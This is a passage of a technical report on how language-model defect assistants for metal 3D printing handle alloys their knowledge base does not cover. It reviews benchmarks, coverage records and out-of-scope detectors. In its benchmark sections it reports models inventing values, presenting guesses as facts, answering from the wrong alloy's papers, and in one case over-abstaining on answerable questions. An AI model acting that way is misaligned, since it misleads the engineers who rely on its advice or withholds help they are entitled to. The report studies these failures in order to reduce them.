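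The models' scores on bounded transfer, which is similar to asking whether a remedy for steel will work in aluminium, were among their better ones, so a model can often help an engineer work out which findings should carry over. The models also did well at limits of inference, which suggests they can usually recognise when evidence is too weak to support a conclusion, at least when the question asks them to. Both results rest on few tasks, and a different selection could change the scores noticeably.

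Dong and colleagues also separated the numerical targets by how the model had to obtain the number. For 49 of them, the question included every input and the model only had to calculate; scores were between 92.38% and 99.05%. Another 476 required the model to estimate a quantity for a described material, and scores were between 22.74% and 31.21%.

If printing follows the same pattern, a model will calculate a keyhole number correctly when given the absorptivity. But if the engineer doesn't have the absorptivity of AlSi10Mg, the model has to estimate it, and the keyhole number may be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

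Dong and colleagues measured how far off the estimates were using the factor error, the larger of estimate ÷ truth and truth ÷ estimate. A factor error of 2 means the estimate was half or double the true value. Over 75 targets, each deployment's median factor error fell between 1.59 and 2.12, so even the best deployment was off by a factor of more than 1.59 on about half of the targets. In a wider set of predictions, Astra was wrong by a factor of ten or more 26 times and Fable 23 times.

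An error of a factor of 1.59 would be serious for a laser setting. AgentAM's formulas put the scan speeds that produce sound 316L at 300 watts between about 430 and 690 mm/s. The geometric mean of those limits is about 545 mm/s, and an estimate that missed it by a factor of 1.59 would be either 343 or 867 mm/s, both outside the window. Any estimate more than about 1.27 times too high or too low would also fall outside. Models may estimate laser settings for common alloys better than they estimate MatScope's targets, which include particle sizes, phase fractions and strengths, because the laser settings probably appear in print more often. But the estimates would have to be considerably better to be useful without a test.

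### A correct mechanism with a wrong number

One MatScope task concerns 7068, a high-strength aluminium alloy, with added titanium carbide particles. Astra and Fable both correctly identified that the particles strengthen the metal and stop its grains from growing. The measured particles averaged 180 nanometres across, in clusters about 6 micrometres apart. Astra estimated a size of 60 nanometres and a spacing of 0.5 micrometres, a twelfth of the measured spacing. Fable's size estimate of 200 nanometres was close, but its spacing estimate of 2 micrometres was a third of the measured value.

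Such an error can affect a design decision. In the simplest formula for particle strengthening, the added strength is inversely proportional to the spacing between particles, so Astra's figure would overstate the added strength twelvefold. An engineer who checked the accompanying explanation against a textbook would find nothing wrong, because the explanation would still be correct.

Another task describes an alloy of iron, cobalt, chromium and vanadium that researchers cold-rolled and then heated to 750 °C for five minutes. The heating almost completely changed the alloy's crystal structure, and Astra, Fable and GPT-6 Sol all predicted this, with estimates between 95% and 100%. The heating also replaced 57.8% of the deformed grains with new ones. All three models predicted this process too, but only Astra's estimate, 50%, was close to the measured figure. Fable's was 80% and Sol's was 25%.

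Dong and colleagues looked at 136 tasks that asked for both a prediction and a mechanism. Each deployment earned the top grade for every prediction and at least 4 out of 5 for every mechanism on between one and four of these tasks. The top grade is demanding, so many of the remaining answers were partly right. Still, a good explanation is poor evidence that the accompanying prediction is good.

A model can also make the right choice while predicting the wrong numbers. In a later part of the benchmark, Fable selected the same heat treatment as the published study, even though the strengths it predicted were below the required minimum. Fable reported the shortfall, but an engineer who trusted its numbers would have rejected the right treatment.

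Models can get the direction of an effect wrong as well as its size, so an engineer cannot safely take the direction from a model and find the size by experiment. Quantitative comparison, which includes direction, had the lowest scores of the ten types. After 12 hours at 450 °C, one processing route left zinc spread more evenly through an aluminium alloy than another, with a standard deviation 40.3% lower. Some deployments ranked the two routes in the wrong order. DeepSeek Pro, asked for a temperature correction for four compositions, answered −40 degrees for each. The true corrections were +61, +55, +36 and +5 degrees. They average 39 degrees, so the model's answer was almost exactly the right size on average, but its sign was wrong for all four compositions.

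### Why explanations come out better

Part of the reason may be that papers repeat mechanisms far more often than measurements. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, found some support for this when they turned a database of materials facts into questions and gave models extra training on them. The models did best when the correct answer had appeared often in that training, while how often the material in the question had appeared made no visible difference. If ordinary training works in a similar way, a model should do well on the idea that fine particles hold grains in place, which many papers mention, and worse on the distance between particle clusters in one batch of 7068, which may appear in only one paper.

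Some useful numbers are rarely published. *MatClaw* (Zhang and Yakobson, 2026) describes an agent that runs materials simulations. The agent wrote code reliably but had trouble with choices such as how long to run a simulation, which researchers learn through experience and rarely write down. Published laser settings are easier to find, but a workshop may never publish the adjustments it makes for its own machine and powder.

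A model may also contain better information than it puts into its answer. Venugopal and colleagues took three models that they had further trained (fine-tuned) to predict band gap, the energy needed to free an electron in a material, and trained simple predictors on the models' internal activity. These predictors did as well as the models' written answers or better. For dielectric constant, a measure of how a material responds to an electric field, they did about three times worse than the written answers. Unused information therefore can't fully explain the models' errors, and it doesn't help an engineer who sees only the written answer.

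A high score on a test of printing knowledge is weak evidence that a model can advise on unfamiliar alloys. In *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, Pak and Barati Farimani (2026) tested small open models with 127 questions in two formats. Gemma 3, which is small enough to run on a good workstation, got about 88% right in multiple choice, and about 93% after training on printing papers. When models had to write short answers, the smaller ones scored around 15 points out of 127, while the larger Gemma 4 scored more than 75. Multiple-choice questions include the correct answer, which an engineer asking about an unfamiliar alloy can't supply. Frontier models would score higher in both formats, but the gap between formats is a reason to ask which one a developer used before relying on a score.

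### Searching papers on related alloys

A developer might try to improve weak estimates by letting the model search the literature. Dong and colleagues tested this with Astra and Fable on twenty cases, chosen because models had failed them, and scored only the 66 targets that had gone wrong. They excluded the papers used to build the tasks from the search, so the models had to reason from related studies, much as a defect assistant would if its knowledge base covered similar alloys but not the one in question.

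The search helped very little. It raised Astra's score by 1.60 percentage points, from 17.82% to 19.42% (95% interval −3.60 to 6.75), and Fable's by 4.22 points, from 15.19% to 19.41% (95% interval 1.01 to 7.73). Astra's true gain may be zero. Neither model fully solved any of the twenty cases. Among 59 numerical estimates, Astra's moved closer to the truth on 14 and further away on 17, while Fable's moved closer on 26 and further away on 23.

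Because of how Dong and colleagues chose the cases, the low scores don't show how well models perform on ordinary alloy questions. The choice could also have inflated or reduced the gains from searching. A model that failed partly by bad luck will tend to improve on a second attempt even without a search, which would make the search look better than it was. But related papers may help least on the hardest questions, which would reduce the gains. The tool also limited the models to three searches per attempt and to passages from only 1,972 of the 25,325 works it ranked. A company with a good library might see larger gains.

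One question was about undercooling in LM6, an aluminium–silicon casting alloy. Undercooling is how far the liquid metal cools below its freezing point before it starts to solidify. One answer used values measured under different cooling conditions in LM25, another aluminium–silicon casting alloy with a different composition. The measurements came from a real paper, but the answer wrongly applied them to LM6 without accounting for these differences.

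This error is harder to catch than an invented number, because an engineer who follows the citation will find the paper and the value, and has to notice that the alloy is wrong. LM25 and LM6 have similar names and uses, so the mismatch is easy to miss.

In another case, Fable found the correct strength of a heat-treated alloy, 386 megapascals, but compared it with a starting strength of 320 instead of 299. That makes the increase about 21%, when it was 29%. In a third case, Fable used papers on related alloys to lower its estimate of fatigue life from 150,000 cycles to 100,000, close to the true figure of 106,000. But it left its estimate at a lower stress at 3 million cycles, about four times the true figure of 740,000.

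Measurements on the alloy itself can be more useful. In MatScope's third part, models forecast a series of results and revise the remaining forecasts as each measurement comes in. One series follows AlSi10Mg, made by laser powder bed fusion, as researchers stretch it. Astra predicted the density of dislocations, tiny faults in the crystal structure, at 5% strain. Its first forecast was 87.4% off. After it received the densities measured earlier in the stretching, the error fell to 7.4%.

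The improvement was less reliable across all twenty series. On 48 numerical forecasts, Astra's average score rose from 32.00% to 37.50%, though the interval for that change includes zero, and Fable's rose from 21.42% to 37.67%. New data sometimes made a good forecast worse. The measured tensile strength of AlSi10Mg strengthened with titanium diboride particles was 431.3 megapascals. Astra first predicted 445, moved to 430 and then went back to 445.

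### Repeated answers

An engineer who doubts a number may ask the same question again. If ten answers agree, it is tempting to trust them.

Venugopal and colleagues tested this kind of agreement in 25 models, running every question ten times. They measured the variety of the answers with response entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of runs that gave a particular answer, and the sum covers all the distinct answers. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones give about 2.3.

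When asked to classify a crystal or complete a fact, models without fine-tuning were usually wrong, but their answers varied, which was a useful warning. When asked to predict a number, they tended to give nearly the same wrong answer each time. GPT-4.1 had the lowest error of these models in predicting band gap, at 1.3 electronvolts, for true values between 0 and 8. Fine-tuning made the numerical predictions more accurate, but their consistency still didn't reliably indicate which ones were right.

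This result may not apply to current models or to alloys, because the newest model in the study was GPT-4.1 and the materials were chemical compounds. Some error was unavoidable, since a formula alone does not determine a compound's band gap. Venugopal and colleagues also ran the models at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time. That can't fully explain the agreement, because answers to the classification questions varied at the same setting.

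Even newer models can give different numerical answers when asked the same question again. Dong and colleagues put the same questions to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 three times and could compare 19 sets of answers for each model. For Astra, the typical gap between the highest and lowest answers in a set was 4.57 times the error allowed for a top grade, and for Opus it was 5.00 times. The gap was within the allowed error in only seven of Astra's sets and four of Opus's.

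The two results fit together if each answer has two sources of error:

answer = true value + shared error + random error

Repeating a question shows how large the random error is, because that error changes from one run to the next. It doesn't reveal the shared error, which comes from the model's training and affects every run alike. Suppose the right speed for an AlSi10Mg part is 1,200 mm/s, but the model's answers centre on 600 because most of what it learned about balling came from steel. Ten answers might fall between 580 and 620 mm/s and look precise, although their average would be half the correct speed.

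Disagreement among the answers is more informative than agreement. If the ten answers run from 500 to 1,500 mm/s, most of them must be far from the right speed, and the engineer should not use any of them without a test. Close agreement rules out only one kind of error. Asking a different model is a slightly better check, but models are trained on much of the same literature and may share a mistake. Printing a single track is a check that doesn't depend on that literature.

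An answer that was right last year may also be different today. Venugopal and colleagues found that, over 18 months, GPT-4o's error on one band-gap test differed from its average by up to 43%, mainly because OpenAI changed the model behind the service in November 2024. A workshop that tests an assistant's advice therefore needs to record which version of the model gave it.

### How often models guess

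A model that lacks a fact may output an absurd answer instead of indicating that it has none. Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti (2025), in *What do Large Language Models know about materials?*, asked small open models for the melting temperatures of the elements and always got one for helium, which does not solidify at any temperature under normal pressure.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions on subjects from law to engineering, measures how often larger models do this. It takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer:

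guess rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly answered + not attempted)

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. These figures aren't comparable with those from before October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced many of the questions.

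The published range of 4% to 59% probably understates the differences. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, which is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It must therefore have answered about 22% incorrectly, which implies a guess rate near 69%.

A model with a high guess rate can still get most answers right. By the same arithmetic, out of 1,000 questions Fable 5.1 would get about 680 right and 220 wrong, and would decline or only partly answer 100. Gemini 4 Carbon would get about 585 right and 45 wrong, and would decline or only partly answer 370. Fable would therefore give nearly 100 more correct answers, but also about 175 more wrong ones. That may be worthwhile for brainstorming but probably not for settings on an aircraft part.

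Models that answer more questions correctly do not necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it answered correctly, yet it guessed on more than half of the rest. Overall rankings can hide this. Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' general index with a score of 65, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, but avoiding wrong answers counts for only 5% of that index.

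The benchmark's questions have definite answers, whereas an engineer asking for a laser setting may be happy with an estimate. A guess does no harm in that case if the engineer knows it is a guess. But models often don't label their guesses, as in AgentAM's runs without its simulations.

MatScope tested the predecessors of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the newer models may well estimate alloy properties better. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark that includes materials science. The benchmark has 206 tasks across eleven fields, an average of fewer than 20 per field, so the overall ranking is little help in judging a model's figures for a particular alloy.

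### Covered and uncovered alloys

None of these studies compares a defect assistant's advice on alloys inside its knowledge base with its advice on alloys outside it. The models in MatScope's first part had no knowledge base. In the second part, Dong and colleagues withheld the papers behind the tasks but did not run a matching test with those papers included, which would have shown how much the missing evidence mattered.

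The nearest comparison involves perovskites, which are crystals studied for use in solar cells, rather than alloys. In *MOTIF*, Jang, Yun and colleagues (2026) sorted 753 perovskites into six chemical families and predicted each family's band gaps from the other five. A conventional statistical model had an average error of 0.122 electronvolts. The best method that took its numbers directly from a language model had an average error of 0.461 electronvolts, nearly four times as large.

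The language model was more useful for sorting the materials into groups. When Jang and colleagues used its groupings to decide which patterns the statistical model should rely on, the average error fell to 0.111. This fits the results for alloys, where models predicted fairly well which relationships would transfer but predicted the values much less well. However, the test hid each family only from the statistical model, and the language model's training data may have included those compounds.

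An alloy missing from a defect assistant's knowledge base can still be common in the model's training text. AlSi10Mg is one of the most widely studied printing alloys, so an assistant built for 316L may give much better general-knowledge advice about it than about CoCrFeNiCu, even though its knowledge base covers neither.

Answers about covered alloys can also be wrong. Awan and colleagues' system made mistakes about process parameters even for the one alloy its papers covered. A warning should reflect how much worse the advice gets when the evidence is missing, which MatScope's scores don't measure. To measure it, developers would need to remove a known alloy's records from an assistant and score the remedies it then recommends.

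## Recording what is covered and noticing when a question falls outside it

A defect assistant can only warn about a gap in its knowledge base if it detects the gap. The most dependable way to detect gaps is to keep a coverage record, a machine-readable list of the materials, processes and conditions that the knowledge base covers. Ordinary software can then check each question against the record before the language model answers.

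### Building the record

A record of what the knowledge base covers needs to include layer thickness as well as alloy names. AgentAM's knowledge base covers 316L, but its 279 simulations all reproduce an experiment with powder layers 137 micrometres thick, and its formulas classify any melt pool shallower than that as lack of fusion. If a workshop prints 316L in layers of 40 micrometres, a track 100 micrometres deep reaches well into the metal below, but it would still be classified as lack of fusion. The engineer might then add energy to a track that was already sound.

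Each entry should therefore combine an alloy, a process, a machine or set of conditions, a defect and a remedy, with a grade for the evidence. *An LLM-based multi-agent system for manufacturing decision support* (2026) divides manufacturing knowledge similarly, with a separate predictive model for each combination of process, material and equipment. A defect assistant also needs the defect and the remedy, because evidence that lower power prevents keyhole pores in an alloy does not help to stop the same alloy from cracking.

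Part of the record for an imaginary workshop might look like this. Every entry is for laser powder bed fusion, and printer A is the workshop's own machine.

| Alloy | Machine or conditions | Defect | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316L | Printer A, 40 µm layers, 150–300 W, 600–1,200 mm/s | Keyhole pores | Reduce the power | A |
| 316L | Printer A, 40 µm layers | Lack of fusion | None recorded | None |
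| 316L | Simulated, 137 µm layers, 160–430 W, 100–1,500 mm/s | Balling | Choose power and speed from AgentAM's formulas | C |
| Ti-6Al-4V | Other printers, 30 µm layers | Keyhole pores | Reduce the power | B |

Grade A means the workshop tested the remedy on its own printed parts. Grade B means other people published experiments on the same alloy and process, and grade C means only simulation supports the remedy.

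The second row records a gap in the evidence for an alloy the workshop otherwise knows well, while AlSi10Mg has no rows at all. The software should treat both as uncovered. The gap still deserves a row, because the row shows that someone looked for evidence and found none.

Such gaps are safer recorded as rows that software looks up than as text in the knowledge base, which a search may miss. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tried something similar to the text approach with questions that have no proper answer. The six models they compared declined to answer between 89% and 99% of the time when all the relevant documents a model retrieved pointed to the question being unanswerable, but only 16% to 20% of the time when the documents all seemed to support an answer. Yet the average rate rose only from 50.2% to 53.8% when synthetic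 documents about what is unknown were added to the collection, perhaps because the search ranked them poorly.

An entry can also depend on evidence from another alloy. AgentAM predicts keyhole pores in 316L when the melt pool's depth is more than 1.25 times its width, a threshold that Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani took from experiments on Inconel 718. They note that the right value depends on the alloy and machine, and published thresholds range from 1.0 to 2.2. The record should include the threshold's source so that nobody mistakes it for a measurement on 316L.

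Filling a gap may take less effort than the original work did. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani built a defect map from 279 simulations, then found in tests that 40 to 50 well-spread simulations were enough to reproduce it.

### From a question to an entry

Suppose an assistant's knowledge base covers Inconel 718, and an engineer reports beads along the tracks of "Alloy 718" brackets printed on a 316L build plate at 285 W and 0.96 m/s.

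The software first has to identify which of the two alloys named in the question the part is made of. Language models are good at this kind of reading. In tests of how AgentAM interprets requests, the model passed on the intended inputs 98.5% of the time. If a question names no alloy, the assistant should ask for one, because assuming the workshop's usual alloy would defeat the purpose of the check.

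The next step is to resolve synonyms. IN718, Inconel 718, Alloy 718 and UNS N07718 are all names for the same alloy, so a literal search for "Alloy 718" would miss an entry under "IN718". Approximate matching is a risky way to fix this. One common method breaks names into three-character fragments and divides the number they share by the number of distinct fragments in both:

- IN718 and IN738 share one fragment (IN7) out of five, a similarity of 0.20.
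- IN718 and Alloy 718 share one fragment (718) out of nine, a similarity of 0.11.

The method therefore rates IN738 as the better match for IN718, although it is a different alloy and much more likely to crack.

Embeddings represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares them with fragment matching on place names. Embeddings put "OKC" near "Oklahoma City", which shares no fragments with it, but they may miss the misspelling "Montegomery", which fragment matching catches easily. Neither method reliably separates two alloys whose names differ by one digit. A human-checked synonym table can separate them, and approximate matching can then suggest corrections for the engineer to confirm.

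Once the name is settled, the software looks up the whole combination of alloy, process, machine, defect and remedy. It should return which fields match and which don't, since having an entry for the right alloy but a different printer is a much smaller gap than having no entry for the alloy.

Checking only the topic of a question does not establish whether the knowledge base covers the material. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who deposit protein structures in a database. A language model screens out off-topic messages before the assistant searches its documents. In a defect assistant that covers only steel, a similar screen would let through a question about pores in the aluminium alloy AlSi10Mg, because printing defects are on-topic.

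### The near-neighbour error

A near-neighbour error occurs when a search returns convincing passages about a similar material and the model answers from them. The answer about LM6 that used measurements from LM25 was an example. Papers on cracking in IN718 and IN738 use nearly all the same words, so a search that ranks passages by similarity can easily return papers on the wrong alloy. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that such a search always returns something, even when the answer is not in the collection.

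Online shops have the same problem. *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (2026) tested ways of matching listings for the same product when many different products had almost identical descriptions apart from a version number or capacity. The simplest methods found about 70% of the true matches, but only about 3% of the matches they proposed were correct.

Telling a language model to decline when the passages are insufficient does not reliably make it decline. Chen and colleagues gave this instruction to 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions for which the passages were insufficient. Mistral-7B, which writes the answers in Awan and colleagues' titanium system, answered 68.0% of them.

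A more reliable check is to label every passage with its alloy when it enters the knowledge base, then ignore any passage whose label doesn't match the alloy in the question. The label has to come from the whole paper, because a 220-word passage from the middle may never name the alloy. Papers that compare several alloys need a separate label for each passage. Awan and colleagues already store the defects, parameters and mechanisms in each passage as separate fields, so adding one for the alloy would be a small change.

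### Checking the numbers

The last check compares the settings in the question with the ranges in the record. Ordinary code should do this, since it is simple arithmetic and a language model may get it wrong. For this reason, *LLM-ADAM* (2026), which screens printing instructions for errors before a build, reads the file, finds the permitted ranges and compares the numbers in separate steps.

Units need care. The engineer's 0.96 m/s is 960 mm/s, and software that read it as 0.96 mm/s would flag an ordinary speed. Confusing a beam's radius with its diameter is worse, because both values may fall inside the permitted range, in which case the software would not flag the mistake.

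When a setting is out of range, AgentAM moves it to the nearest limit. A request for 500 watts returns a prediction for 430 watts with a marker, and the language model has instructions to tell the user which value it used. This prevents the formulas from extrapolating, but the engineer gets a prediction for a setting they didn't request and depends on the model to mention the change. When the assistant is recommending a remedy, returning an error is safer.

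Checking each setting separately can also miss gaps. Suppose one study tested an alloy at 200 watts and 300 to 800 mm/s, and another tested it at 350 watts and 1,200 to 1,500 mm/s. A record that merged them would show coverage from 200 to 350 watts and from 300 to 1,500 mm/s. A setting of 350 watts at 300 mm/s would count as covered, even though neither study tested anything close to it and it delivers far more energy than any combination they tested. Keeping the tested points and measuring the distance to the nearest one avoids this.

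### DeclineCraft

If these checks fail, the language model may still detect that it lacks the answer. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured how often models do so, using 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025, which contains the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 concern features that the wiki documented later, so neither the copy nor the models' training data should contain the answers.

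One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on copper horse armor until July 2025. The search returned passages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, each with its own armor value. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages did not contain the answer, which Thakur and colleagues count as a correct abstention. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without a search, made up a value of 8.

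When asked about copper horse armor, Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item and would provide 0 points, then gave the value for golden horse armor. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial, which means the model rejects something in the question without the information to tell whether it is false. They count it as a failure because an item missing from an old copy of the wiki may well exist today. A defect assistant would make the same mistake if it told an engineer that a new alloy did not exist and gave settings for a similar one.

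Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models. They ran 13 of them both with and without extended reasoning, which made 40 configurations in total. They tested each configuration with no search, with a single search that returned five passages, and with an iterative search in which the model could request up to two more rounds.

| Average over 40 configurations | No search | Single search | Iterative search |
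|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention on the 300 unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Premise denial on the same questions | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Accuracy on the 700 answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations. Iterative search then significantly lowered it in 30 and raised it in none, while improving accuracy by less than one percentage point.

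In one example, GPT-OSS 120B was asked about the Sulfur Cube, a creature new to the game, and correctly abstained after one search. Further searches made a near-neighbour error possible by turning up the page on the Magma Cube. The model declared that the two were the same creature and answered from that page. The amount of text may also matter, because fetching ten passages at once instead of five lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7% in the 11 models that Thakur and colleagues tested this way.

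Xie and colleagues also found that more searching makes models less willing to abstain, but in their tests even the first searches did harm. Models abstained on 54.7% of unanswerable questions without search and 47.7% with it. This is probably because many of their questions are visibly unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. A model can recognise that without searching, and the search only adds distractions. Nothing in a question about copper horse armor shows that the answer is missing, so a failed search gives the model useful information. The same is true of questions about uncovered alloys.

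Each DeclineCraft question begins with a short description of what the player is doing. When Thakur and colleagues removed these descriptions, average correct abstention in ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. If an engineer describes the part, the printer and the history of the problem, those details will probably retrieve familiar but unhelpful passages in the same way. The assistant could reduce this by searching with only the alloy, the defect and the settings.

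Buying a newer or larger model may not help much. With a single search, the rate of correct abstention ranged from 13.0% to 87.7% across the configurations and was not significantly related to model size or release date. However, the 27 models tested did not include the leading ones, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, which might do better.

Training a model to abstain can make it decline too many questions. Trust-Align 3B, which was trained this way, abstained correctly 89.3% of the time, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered. A workshop would soon stop using an assistant that declined more than half of the reasonable questions it was asked.

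### How far Minecraft can stand in for alloys

A search for aluminium 7068 may return papers on similar alloys, such as 7050 and 7075, if the knowledge base doesn't cover it. Minecraft items also come in families of near-identical variants, and a search for a missing one returns convincing pages about the others.

A model can answer some DeclineCraft questions only by assuming that an old rule applies to a new item, for example that copper tools accept an enchantment because iron tools do. Thakur and colleagues ruled that a model should abstain on these. The guess might be right, but neither the wiki nor the model's training establishes it.

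An engineer would not want a ruling this strict for every question about an alloy. The game's designers can give copper any properties they like, but metals obey the same physics, and Gan and colleagues' keyhole law held for steel, titanium and aluminium. An engineer can therefore have good reasons to expect that slowing the laser will reduce beads in a new alloy. The ruling is still right for the coverage record, because even a sensible inference from steel is not evidence about aluminium. The software should treat the question as uncovered. How the assistant then uses the inference is a separate decision.

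A more serious difference is that DeclineCraft concerns facts missing from both the wiki and the model's training, whereas a model may know a good deal about an alloy its knowledge base doesn't cover, such as AlSi10Mg. A correct answer from memory would be good behavior by DeclineCraft's standards, but it would still be outside the knowledge base. The benchmark's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a defect assistant would notice that an alloy isn't covered. The finding that one search helps and further searches hurt is more likely to apply to such an assistant, although Thakur and colleagues caution that they tested only one subject.

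### Statistical detectors

A record can't list every way a question might be unusual. For example, an engineer may mention powder left open overnight, and the record has no field for that. Statistical detectors are meant to catch such cases by scoring each question and flagging it if the score passes a threshold.

The simplest score is retrieval similarity, which is how close the question is to its nearest neighbours in the knowledge base. It needs no training, only stored texts and a threshold. In *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested it on questions drawn from obstetrics and gynaecology guidelines. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random out-of-scope question as more suspicious than a random in-scope one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect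 detector scores 1.

Similarity scored above 0.998 on questions from plainly different sources. It scored 0.855 on a harder test, in which a language model rewrote in-scope questions for other specialties, for example by replacing "uterus" with "prostate". At the threshold Shankar and colleagues had set in advance, its average error rate on these rewritten questions was above 42%, not much better than guessing. Replacing 316L with AlSi10Mg in a question about pores would be the same kind of change.

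Shankar and colleagues' own detector is an energy-based model, a small neural network that learns to give low scores, or "energies", to in-scope questions and high scores to others. It reached 0.961 on the hard questions, slightly ahead of an ordinary classifier at about 0.950. The drawback is the training data, which consisted of 100,000 representative questions, each paired with a hard out-of-scope version, and many easy out-of-scope questions. Both kinds of out-of-scope question were necessary. Detectors trained with only the hard ones did badly on plainly irrelevant questions, and the ordinary classifier fell to 0.577 on the hard questions when trained with only the easy ones.

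Hard examples with unusual powders, atmospheres or part shapes would be more useful for training a defect assistant's detector than examples made by swapping alloy names. Swapped names would teach the detector to do imperfectly what the synonym table does exactly. Someone who knows the process would have to write the more useful examples. Artificial examples may still differ from what people ask, a limitation that Shankar and colleagues acknowledge. They also haven't tested their detector with clinicians or as part of a complete assistant.

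Another option is to use the model's own confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and took the probability it gave to its chosen option as its confidence. They adjusted these probabilities using 1,000 other questions with known answers, and the adjusted confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90. Confidence that the model stated in words was less accurate.

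This method needs access to the model's probabilities and a set of questions with known answers. It is also much easier to apply to a choice between four options than to a paragraph of advice about balling. Asking the model for the same number several times is no substitute, because it can give the same wrong answer each time.

Even a perfect confidence score could not replace the coverage check, because it measures how likely an answer is to be correct rather than whether the knowledge base supports it. Chen and colleagues tested this distinction with invented news stories, which no model could have seen in training. With a small model, four methods that work from a generated answer were barely better than chance at telling sufficient passages from insufficient ones, scoring between 0.503 and 0.520, where chance is 0.5.

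Chen and colleagues' own method, RINSE, reads the question and the retrieved passages before the model writes an answer. It checks whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any of them seems to contain an answer, and whether a small language model treats them as sufficient when read together. It scored 0.773 on the same stories. This method is closer to what a defect assistant needs, but the practical gain was modest. As a filter in front of the 12 models, RINSE reduced the share of insufficient cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also reduced the share of properly supported questions they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%.

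Developers should test any of these detectors on questions that resemble covered ones but fall outside the knowledge base. Chen and colleagues found that counting how many of a question's words appear in a passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. The score fell to 0.573 for unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage.

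### How many flags would be right

Suppose engineers ask an assistant 1,000 questions, 100 of them about uncovered materials. A detector flags 90% of the uncovered questions and wrongly flags 10% of the covered ones. It produces 90 true flags (90% of 100) and 90 false flags (10% of 900), so only half its flags are correct, even though it classifies 90% of all the questions correctly.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of questions that are uncovered. For the same detector:

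| Uncovered questions in 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |

Published detectors give similar results. In DeclineCraft, Gemma 4 31B without extended reasoning abstained correctly on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and failed to attempt 4.3% of the answerable ones. If 100 of 1,000 questions fell outside the knowledge base, those rates would give about 83 correct flags and 39 false ones, so roughly two flags in three would be right.

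Shankar and colleagues report that when their detector classifies 95% of one group of questions correctly, it misclassifies 23.5% of the other, but they do not specify which group is covered and which is uncovered. If the detector catches 95% of the uncovered questions, the workshop gets 95 true flags and about 212 false ones. If it instead leaves 95% of the covered questions unflagged, the workshop gets about 77 true flags and 45 false ones. Anyone choosing a detector should ask for both error rates at the threshold they intend to use.

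A lookup in the coverage record should produce far fewer false flags, because it compares names and numbers exactly. Suppose that 80 of the 100 uncovered questions name an alloy with no entry, and the lookup catches all of them without a false flag. The statistical detector then has to find the remaining 20 among 920 questions. At the same error rates, it would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 90 covered questions. Adding the detector would raise the total caught from 80 to 98, but five out of six of its flags would be false. For half of its flags to be right again, the developer would have to cut its false-flag rate from 10% to 2% without losing any of the 18.

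A workshop can estimate its base rate by having someone compare a few hundred past questions with the record. Without that figure, it can't tell whether most of a detector's flags will be right.

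## Keeping general knowledge from passing as curated advice

An assistant can detect that AlSi10Mg is missing from its knowledge base and still give the engineer a scan speed that reads like a curated one. Developers can try to prevent this by instructing the language model to use only the information it is given, by controlling what the assistant's tools return to the model, or by adding software that checks the finished answer against fixed rules. In the tests so far, a short instruction worked surprisingly well when the gap was obvious but badly when the information only looked sufficient. Clear messages from tools eliminated some fabrications, while the rule-based checks caught little beyond the patterns their developers had anticipated.

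### Instructions to the model

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests what models do when their reference material covers only part of a question. In one case, a student asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough. The material covers only the first two points.

The test used five such three-part questions, on UK immigration, studying abroad and software tools. Mohammadi paired each question with six versions of the reference material, making 30 cases. Each version covered one, two or all three parts of the question. The incomplete versions were supposed to contain a trap, meaning text that suggested a conclusion about a missing part without supporting it. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered every case five times, and Haiku then judged each part of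 each answer.

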